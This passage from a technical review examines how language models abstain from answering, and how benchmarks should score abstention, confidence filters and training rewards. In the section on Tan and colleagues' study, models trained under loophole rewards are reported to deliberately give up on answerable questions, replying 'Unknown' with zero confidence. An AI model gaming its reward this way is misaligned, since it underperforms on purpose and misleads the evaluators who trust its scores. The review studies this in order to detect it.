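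A filter would probably have done much better. GPT-4o's probability for its chosen option had a ROC AUC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, so releasing the same number of answers, starting with the most probable, should have kept far more of the correct ones. In this case, testing the model alone would greatly understate how well a system built on it could abstain.

The study also suggests that Wang and colleagues may have underestimated how much models use their confidence. In all four models, stated confidence and answer probability each helped predict abstention after accounting for the other, and the two were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). A model that acts partly on a signal it doesn't state will look inconsistent when its decisions are compared with its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it doesn't change their models' scores,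 which depend only on the answers given.

### A best guess after every abstention

Judging a model's abstentions is difficult because the answers it would have given are missing. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, get around this with a two-stage protocol. The model first answers or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must then give its best guess, which the researchers grade but treat as withheld. (Their prompts ask for both in the same reply, so the model knows in advance that it will have to guess, which might affect how readily it abstains.)

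I-CALM is a prompt. It contains a request for a confidence figure, a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The following figures are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. They are per 100 questions, calculated from the reported rates.

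| | Answered | Abstained, then guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |

The model withheld 35 of its 55 wrong answers (64%) and released 36 of its 45 right ones (80%). Zong and colleagues add these two shares and subtract 1, which gives 0.44. This measure is 1 for perfect abstention and 0 for random abstention, regardless of how many questions the model answers.

The best guesses make it possible to test whether a filter would have chosen better. Zong and colleagues collected answers and confidence figures with a plainer prompt, then released the most confident answers until coverage matched I-CALM's.

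| | I-CALM | Filter on stated confidence | Difference relative to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.444 | 0.482 | −8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.380 | 0.328 | +16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.490 | 0.275 | +78% |

They report an average improvement of 28.7%, which is the mean of the three percentages in the last column. Most of it comes from the oldest and weakest model, and for GPT-5 mini the filter was better. (An appendix gives the API name for GPT-5 mini as gpt-5.5, so it is unclear which model they queried.)

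Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 points per question and the filter about 0.37, both less than the 0.40 that abstaining every time would have earned. The break-even confidence for answering is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7, but only 64.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were right.

The prompt changes the model's behaviour. When the five principles were removed, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered rose from 56% to 68%, and its error rate rose from 36% to 42%. When the request for a confidence figure was removed, it answered 25% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones to abstain on. Asking a model for its confidence can therefore change the decisions a benchmark is meant to measure.

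### Why only some models respond to penalties

In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, with one exception. RiskEval found almost no change in abstention. The two experiments differ in at least three ways.

The tasks differ, since SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, while Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA often require a long solution. Wu and colleagues found that models identified bad bets in a pure gambling task but often took them when they also had to answer a hard question. The models differ too, since the *Nature* experiment used leading models from four companies and RiskEval used mostly smaller ones.

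The prompt wording may matter most. The *Nature* prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, and their example rubric stated the threshold. With RiskEval's prompt, the model had to work out the threshold itself, and the prompt included the instruction "Provide your best answer", which could easily encourage answering. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, but almost nothing changed.

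Zong and colleagues have direct evidence that rewards and penalties work differently. They changed one payoff at a time for GPT-5 mini, without the five principles.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers released | Error rate of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 48% | 90% | 42% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 47% | 91% | 43% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | 78% | 68% | 29% |

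Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect, although it raises the break-even confidence from 0.7 to 0.994. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model was still far from following the incentive. Abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so it should never have answered. The stronger response to rewards may help explain why the partial-credit prompts worked, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check with penalty wording. Nobody has yet varied the task, the model and the wording in one experiment.

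Small changes in wording can matter as much as the payoffs. The prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases at a stated threshold of 100%. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of them, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain on every question. Picking the prompt this way is reasonable for showing that a model can follow a threshold, but a benchmark that did so would overstate how well the model follows thresholds in ordinary use.

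Stated confidence seems less sensitive to changes in the prompt than the decision to abstain. When Zong and colleagues paraphrased their request to GPT-4o mini and changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100, the quality of its confidence figures stayed about the same. That favours a filter for anyone who needs predictable behaviour. A benchmark that tests the model's own decisions should use several wordings and publish the results for each.

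### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule at λ = 1, applied during training. For each question the model samples several responses, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

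In principle, a developer could make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 73.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 72.7% |
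| +0.5 | 0.75 | 72.7% |

Although the three rewards for abstaining differed greatly, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across them in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In a wider sweep, the models answered almost everything when abstaining earned the same as a wrong answer (−1). Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 cut coverage sharply, but further increases had little consistent effect.

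Part of the reason may be that this kind of training compares the responses sampled for each question, so the reward for abstaining has no effect when all of them are answers. Terven and colleagues make the same point about their own reward, which is the threshold form of the scoring. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers by 0.2, so right answers still score exactly 1 point more than wrong ones and training proceeds as before. The penalty can affect what the model learns only when some of the sampled responses are abstentions and others are answers.

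A model trained this way has one built-in level of caution. A benchmark can still test it without a separate filter, but if the benchmark uses only one penalty for wrong answers, it will favour whichever model's caution happens to match that penalty.

### Training a model to state its confidence

RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the decision to abstain for later. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and earns

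1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong.

The RLCR reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Suppose the model played the answer-or-abstain game at every threshold between 0 and 1, answering whenever its confidence exceeded the threshold. Its average score in the threshold form, multiplied by two, would equal the RLCR reward. At a confidence of 0.6, for example, the reward is 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model for all penalties at once, provided that something applies the threshold afterwards.

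The balance between the point for correctness and the Brier penalty determines whether a model gains by deliberately answering wrong. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence. Under RLCR, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so trying is better whenever p is above 0. With the Brier penalty alone, trying earns −p(1 − p), which is below 0 unless the model is certain, so the deliberately wrong answer is better on almost every question. Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the point for correctness gives 2p² − p for trying, so the deliberately wrong answer is better whenever p is below one half.

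*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models find these loopholes. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on questions about supplied passages, with two passages removed at random.

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
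| Correctness only | p | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results fit the theory well. With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

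The theory doesn't predict every case. On one mathematics dataset the doubled penalty did almost no harm, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. One reward that should have been safe lowered accuracy on easy problems in the second dataset from 53% to 33%. All the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

RLCR's lesson for benchmarks is that they should test the whole system, including any filter. A model that always answers and states an honest confidence would seem to answer too readily in a test of its own abstentions, yet a simple confidence threshold could make it a very good selective system. Tan and colleagues' results also show why evaluators should measure forced-answer accuracy both before and after training. Without both measurements, they could mistake a model that has learned to give up on hard questions for one that knows its limits.

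### A learned selector and reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues compared training the model with training a filter, using Qwen3-14B with extended reasoning turned off. The test used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. The confidence thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

The basic filter used P(True), calibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. The learned selector was a small set of extra weights for the same model. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to predict which answers were right, then calibrated it the same way. They tested both filters on the same answers from the original model.

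The reinforcement-learning runs instead changed the answering model. Terven and colleagues tried four variants, each with three random seeds. The table averages results over the two thresholds and includes the variant with the best average.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: selective risk | TriviaQA: utility | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: selective risk | NQ-Open: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
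| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the basic filter and made fewer errors. Utility rose by 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), with a gain for every seed. Refitting the P(True) score with the same 8,000 labels did not improve results, so the gain came from learning new features of the questions and answers. The selector's ROC AUC was 0.852, versus 0.779 for P(True).

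Almost all of the rise in coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% comes from the stricter threshold. At that threshold, the basic filter released only two of 2,000 answers, both right, while the selector released about 21%, of which 11.3% were wrong. At a threshold of 0.65, both released about 40% of the answers, and the selector cut the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. This second comparison is better evidence that the selector picks answers well.

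The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold improved utility with two seeds and reduced it with the third. Even the trained models hardly responded to the threshold in the prompt: raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

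Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach abstention, since each of these runs used only 504 training questions, while the selector had 2,000. Even with fewer questions, each run took about two hours, compared with less than 40 minutes for a selector, so the selector was the better use of time on this hardware.

The filter was weakest on NQ-Open. The selector had a higher average utility there than the basic filter but still did worse than never answering. At the 0.65 threshold, only about 54% of the answers it released were right. Its ranking was decent, with a ROC AUC of 0.787, so the main problem was probably that a calibration fitted to TriviaQA didn't carry over to NQ-Open.

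The grading was also too strict. It required an exact match with a reference answer, and a partial human review found 40 right answers marked wrong. Correcting these grades moved the selector's utility on NQ-Open to −0.004, with a 95% interval that includes 0. So the selector may not be worse than constant abstention there, but nothing shows that it is better.

A whole-system benchmark therefore needs questions from outside the selector's training data. On TriviaQA alone, this selector would look ready for use.

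### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A model that decides for itself when to abstain usually answers a different number of questions than a model with a separate filter, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the filter until it let through the same share of questions as the trained model answered. They then split any difference in errors into the part due to better answers and the part due to abstaining on the right questions.

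This example uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA. The filter uses semantic entropy, which measures agreement between sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. The counts per 100 questions are calculated from the reported rates.

| | Filter on the original model | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before abstention or training | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 0 | 4.5 |
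| Original errors avoided by abstaining | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Questions answered | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL had the lower error rate entirely because it answered better. It was no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain. The same was true on average over three models and three datasets. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those where the filter did. For a weaker filter based on token probabilities, the figure was only 59.5%, so comparing TruthRL with that filter would have made it look good at choosing when to abstain.

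Zhang and colleagues trained the model only to answer correctly, then added a filter that uses a probe of the model's internal activations to decide when to abstain. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, which trains the model itself to abstain, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average advantage over two other ways of training a model to abstain was 8 and 9 points.

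The margin over TruthRL is small and uneven. It was about 5 points for Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model in the study, but TruthRL was slightly better on average for the other two models. Training for accuracy also weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, particularly for Llama. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. They fitted and tested it on questions from the same dataset, so the study doesn't show whether it would avoid the kind of failure Terven and colleagues saw on NQ-Open.

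The two studies make a fairly strong case for a separate filter when the developer has labelled examples of the questions users will ask. The filter is at least as good as the model at picking out errors, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining. The case is weaker without those labels or when users can only reach the model through a chat window.

Zhang and colleagues' breakdown also affects how a benchmark should present its results. Someone choosing a product can compare finished systems and ignore where the improvement comes from. A researcher who claims to have taught a model to abstain needs to compare it with an equally well-trained answerer and a good filter, because better answers alone could lower the error rate.

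A developer can also combine the two by filtering the answers of a model that already abstains. With Qwen3-8B, adding a probe to TruthRL sometimes beat the separate approach at low coverage, but did worse near TruthRL's own coverage on two of the three datasets. The combination can only make the system more cautious, because a filter can't release an answer that the model never wrote. On Natural Questions, TruthRL had already abstained on about half the questions. Asking for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues do, would supply those answers.

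## Which numbers should a benchmark report?

Readers can work out a system's score at any penalty from its shares of right and wrong answers, but most won't, and a leaderboard needs some measure to rank systems by. It could use a net score at one penalty, scores at several penalties, or the area under a risk-coverage curve, and the choice can change which system ranks first.

### One net score at one penalty

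AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, ranks models by a single net score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that an automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify a penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

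Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This score is net utility at λ = 1, multiplied by 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct.

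At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the score and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error. That would make the test more tolerant of guessing by lowering the break-even confidence from 0.5 to 0.33. But that ranking is a real finding about the other models, and the simplest way to handle it is to include an always-abstain row in the results.

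In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67. Across 86 models, scores on the new public questions and the private ones differed by 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign at launch that models had memorized the public set.

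### How an accurate model gets a high "hallucination rate"

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct:

i / (p + i + a).

The rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. It doesn't measure how often a user will see a wrong answer, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. At its maximum reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its responses are wrong. The table compares it with an invented weak model that makes the same number of errors. The table counts all other responses as abstentions.

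| Per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 (Max) | Invented weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / other | 79 / 12 / 9 | 20 / 12 / 68 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 15% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 38% |
| Net score | 67 | 8 |

The weak model looks almost four times better than Fable on hallucination rate, yet its answers are nearly three times as likely to be wrong. Fable's hallucination rate is high because it got all but 21 questions right, so its 12 errors are a large share of those 21.

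A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a very low rate by abstaining often. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 1%. On version 1.1, a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate.

The name is also easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions, which matches its net score of 13.

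This matters for the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, but splits it into 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. The net score itself isn't used. Fable 5.2 therefore earns about

10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04

index points. Suppose it now answered one of its nine remaining questions correctly and changed nothing else. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its 12 errors would now be 60% of its 20 failures, so it would earn 8 + 2 = 10.00 points. The model would know more, make no more mistakes and score slightly lower. This happens whenever the share of wrong answers exceeds 2 × (1 − accuracy)², which is about 9% at Fable's accuracy. The loss is tiny, but the formula discourages a very accurate model from replacing abstentions with right answers. The net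 score doesn't have this problem.

### Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon change places

The net score still depends on the choice of λ = 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a good model to compare with Fable because it abstains much more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 at the high reasoning setting. Its share of wrong answers is therefore 0.11 × 42%, or about 4.6%. (The current leaderboard lists Carbon with a rate of 4%, but that is for the medium setting, so combining it with a net score of 54 would mix two different systems.)

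The two models tie when

79 − 12λ = 58 − 4.6λ,

which gives λ ≈ 2.8, or a break-even confidence of about 0.74. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.3. The next table adds Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model with an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Points per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Always abstain |
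|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong | 79 / 12 | 58 / 4.6 | 48 / 2.1 | 0 / 0 |
| λ = 0 | 79 | 58 | 48 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 67 | 53 | 46 | 0 |
| λ = 3 | 43 | 44 | 42 | 0 |
| λ = 9 | −29 | 17 | 29 | 0 |
| λ = 20 | −161 | −34 | 6 | 0 |

Fable leads by 13 points at the benchmark's own penalty. At λ = 3, the three models score about the same, and at λ = 9 their order is reversed. Someone who needs 90% confidence before acting on an answer would do better with Argon, the least accurate of the three, than with Fable.

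The models gave these answers without being told the penalty. If the question stated a penalty of 9, Fable might abstain more and score higher than both Gemini models. The table is a good guide for people who use the models with their default behavior. It can't show which model would adjust best to a stated penalty, or which has the most knowledge, since Carbon didn't attempt, or only partly answered, about 37 of every 100 questions.

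Reporting utility at several penalties takes more compute when the model is told the penalty, because four penalties require four runs. If the answers are fixed, a benchmark can rescore them at other penalties without running the model again.

### Risk-coverage curves and their areas

When testers have a confidence score for every answer, they can publish the whole risk-coverage curve. A reader can then pick a penalty and calculate the utility at each point as

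coverage × (1 − risk − λ × risk).

The curve contains more information than any single score, but two curves often cross, in which case neither system is better overall. A model that decides for itself whether to answer and returns only text produces one point for each prompt instead of a curve.

The area measures turn the curve into one number. With N answers sorted from most to least confident, E(k) is the number of errors among the first k.

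- AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of E(k)/k over all k from 1 to N. This is the average selective risk across every level of coverage. Lower is better.
- AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the average of E(k)/N. It uses the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, so errors at low coverage count for less. Lower is better.
- AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averages the accuracy of the released answers as the system rejects more of them. Over the same set of points, it equals 1 − AURC, so higher is better.

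These measures can disagree in simple cases. Suppose System P gets nine of ten questions right but is most confident in its one wrong answer. System Q gets only five right but is more confident in all five than in any of its wrong answers.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong | 9 / 1 | 5 / 5 |
| AURC | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| AUARC | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Best total at λ = 1 | 8 | 5 |
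| Best total at λ = 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Best total at λ = 9 | 0 | 5 |

AURC and AUARC favour Q, while AUGRC favours P. The better choice depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. P does best by releasing either everything, which earns 9 − λ, or nothing. Q can earn 5 at any penalty by releasing its first five answers. P is therefore better when λ is below 4, and Q is better when it is above 4. The three areas can't reflect this because none of them includes a penalty.

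AURC penalizes P so heavily because the error at the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at every coverage, and most at the lowest. In a test of 1,000 questions, AURC gives an error at the top about 11 times the weight of one in the middle, while AUGRC gives it twice the weight. A few mislabelled questions that a model answers correctly with high confidence can therefore worsen its AURC considerably.

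All three areas also weight every level of coverage equally, so half of the weight falls on settings where the system answers fewer than half of the questions. Many companies would never deploy a system that answers so few.

The areas mix accuracy with discrimination as well. For a large test, if e is the share of wrong answers when the model answers everything,

AUGRC ≈ e × [(1 − e)(1 − ROC AUC) + e/2].

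In the earlier invented example of agreement between samples, reasoning cut errors from 40% to 20%, but ROC AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.625. AUGRC improved from 0.14 to 0.08. That correctly shows that the system got better, but it hides that its confidence got worse at ranking answers. Researchers who want to know whether a new confidence signal works should report ROC AUC and accuracy separately.

### Averaging over every threshold

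Another way to get a single number is to average over penalties. Artificial Analysis does this in its Decision Index, which is mainly for models that choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. If p is the probability of the chosen option, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Decision Score for a question is

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

This is the RLCR training reward on a different scale. It therefore averages the partial-credit score over every threshold τ from 0 to 1, and a model earns its highest average score by reporting its true probability of being right.

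The main drawback of weighting thresholds equally is that high stakes count for little. Penalties below 1 get half the weight in the average, and penalties above 19 get only 5%. Suppose model X is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.9, while model Y is right 92% of the time and always reports 1. Y gets the higher Decision Score, 92 to 90.5. But at λ = 20, X would abstain on everything and score 0, while Y would answer everything and lose a net 68 points per 100 questions.

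The scale also has an unusual baseline, because a model that always reports a probability of 0, and so never answers, scores 50 out of 100. A score of 55 is therefore only slightly better than never answering.

### Grading errors set a ceiling on the penalty

A harsh penalty magnifies every mistake in the grading. Suppose a grader marks a share ε of right answers as wrong. A perfect model that answers everything then scores

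(1 − ε) − ελ = 1 − ε(1 + λ),

which is zero when ε = 1/(1 + λ), or 1 − τ. With 5% of right answers marked wrong, a perfect model scores 0.90 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 4, but −0.05 at λ = 20. A model that abstained on every question would beat it. For a perfect model to score at least 0.9 at λ = 20, the grader could reject no more than about one right answer in 200.

| Right answers marked wrong | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
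|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.975 | 0.895 | 0.495 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −4.05 |

Some grading decisions are also debatable. Jackson and colleagues' instructions to the grader include a question about a version of the software library NumPy, with the reference answer "1.5.0". The grader must mark "1.5" incorrect because it is incomplete, though many programmers would accept "1.5". This decision changes the score by 2 points at λ = 1 and by 21 points at λ = 20.

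Argon's results limit how often the AA-Omniscience grader could have marked its right answers wrong. The grader marked about 48% of Argon's responses right and only about 2.1% wrong. Even if all the responses marked wrong were actually right, the grader would have rejected only about 4% of Argon's right answers.

Even if the grader wrongly rejected only 2% of every model's right answers, correcting for this would raise Argon's score at λ = 20 from 6 to 27. The penalty at which Fable and Carbon swap ranks would move only from 2.8 to 3.1. Rankings at moderate penalties can therefore be fairly robust even when absolute scores at high penalties are not.

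Faulty questions have the same effect as faulty grading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% on nine widely used benchmarks, with GSM8K the worst. However, the chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If so, 21 of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions were faulty, and we can infer little about the rest. But even if only 1% of questions were faulty, a perfect model's score at λ = 20 would fall from 1 to 0.79.

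### Confidence intervals and tuned thresholds

If a system gets a share r of questions right and a share w wrong, the variance of its score on a single question is

r + λ²w − (r − λw)².

Dividing the variance of the per-question scores by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error. On 3,000 questions, Fable's net score of 67 has a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. Fable also holds second and third place on the leaderboard, at lower reasoning settings, with scores of 65 and 64. To judge whether differences this small could be due to chance, a reader would need an interval for the difference between two settings, calculated from their score differences on each question.

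The interval widens quickly as the penalty rises. At λ = 20, Argon scores 6 points with an interval of about ±11, so even 3,000 questions are too few to show that it beats constant abstention. Jackson and colleagues justified running each model only once by repeating the test ten times for some models and finding a standard deviation below 0.005 (presumably before multiplying by 100). The score therefore changes little between runs on the same questions, but it could still change with a different set of questions.

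Choosing the threshold on the test questions adds a bias that these intervals don't cover. Suppose a model is right half the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. At λ = 1, every threshold has a true utility of zero. But on a test of 30 questions, the highest-scoring threshold will score about 3.9 points on average, or 0.13 per question. With 3,000 questions, the bias falls to about 0.014 per question.

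### Tokens, and the price of abstaining

The comparison between Fable and Carbon also doesn't control for how much computation each used. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $7.76 for Carbon at the high setting. These figures cover the whole index, so they don't show the cost of a short factual question, but they show that the two models didn't have equal budgets. Reasoning effort can also change how cautious a model is. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. A benchmark should therefore report the effort setting and the average number of tokens per question, and ideally results at two or more budgets.

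Abstaining has a price too, if someone then has to look up the answer. If each abstention loses κ (kappa) points, the break-even confidence falls and always abstaining scores −κ per question instead of 0. If we treat partly correct answers as abstentions, Fable abstains on 9 questions per 100 and Carbon on about 37. They then tie when

λ ≈ 2.8 + 3.8κ.

If an abstention loses half a point, the tie moves to a wrong-answer penalty of about 4.8, so an office where every unanswered question takes up staff time may prefer Fable at penalties where Carbon would otherwise win. No single deduction for abstaining suits every user, but users can apply their own if a benchmark reports the number of abstentions separately from partly correct answers. AA-Omniscience's headline numbers combine the two.

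### Who had adopted penalties by late 2026

Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream tests themselves to penalize errors, but the Intelligence Index has mostly not adopted this. It gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations, a small step in that direction. However, two other question-answering tests in the index, HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2, score both mistakes and abstentions as zero. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, also collects a confidence score with every answer, but the index uses only accuracy.

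The Decision Index goes much further, basing 85% of its total on the Decision Score. Its multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam also includes an option to decline. However, the index is mainly for a specialized kind of model and includes far fewer models.

There is less evidence about developers' own reports. Google DeepMind (2025) published FACTS, a suite of factuality tests, in December, three months after Kalai and colleagues' preprint, and reported the results as accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, but that result alone doesn't show how often the model guessed. Around the same time, the model also led AA-Omniscience with a score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. Outside testers seem to have adopted penalties for wrong answers faster than developers, but a few examples can't establish how common penalties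 are in model cards.

### A reporting template

The template below is for a model that decides for itself whether to answer. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model R, high reasoning effort, no search, no filter | Separate tests of model and filter |
| Questions | 2,000 private factual questions | Ordinary benchmark practice |
| Instructions | Penalty and break-even confidence stated; median result of five wordings | Open rubrics, from Kalai and colleagues; the wording effects Kumaran and colleagues found |
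| Forced-answer accuracy | 68% | Tests that require every answer |
| ROC AUC of stated confidence | 0.84, including best guesses after abstentions | Selective classification; the two-stage protocol of Zong and colleagues |
| Average reasoning tokens | 3,100 per question | Token budgets, from Jurayj and colleagues |
| Price of an abstention | 0 | Chow's rejection cost |
| Grading check | People reviewed all 20 answers marked wrong at λ = 20, and 100 marked right | The grading problem described above |

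The results then need one row per penalty, with the counts included so that readers can calculate anything else they want.

| Penalty λ | Right / wrong / abstained | Coverage | Selective risk | Net utility (95% interval) | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,360 / 640 / 0 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,280 / 240 / 480 | 76% | 15.8% | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,120 / 100 / 780 | 61% | 8.2% | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0 |
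| 20 | 700 / 20 / 1,280 | 36% | 2.8% | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0 |

The counts let readers check whether the model follows the stated penalty. When λ rose from 4 to 20, the model withheld another 500 answers, of which 420 (84%) were right. That accuracy falls between the break-even confidences for the two penalties, 0.8 and 0.952, as it should if the model follows the penalty.

The grading check matters most in the last row. If the reviewers find that six of the 20 "wrong" answers were really right, net utility rises from 0.15 to 0.21. But if they check 100 of the 700 answers marked right and find no mistakes, up to about 3% of the 700 could still be wrong. An error rate of 3% would lower the utility by about 0.22, making it negative. Results at λ = 20 therefore need a much larger check of the answers marked right, and perhaps a complete one.

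For a system with a confidence filter, the report would include a second results table and identify the separate questions used to set the filter's thresholds. A tester could also follow Geifman and El-Yaniv in adding a certified error limit for questions from a named source.

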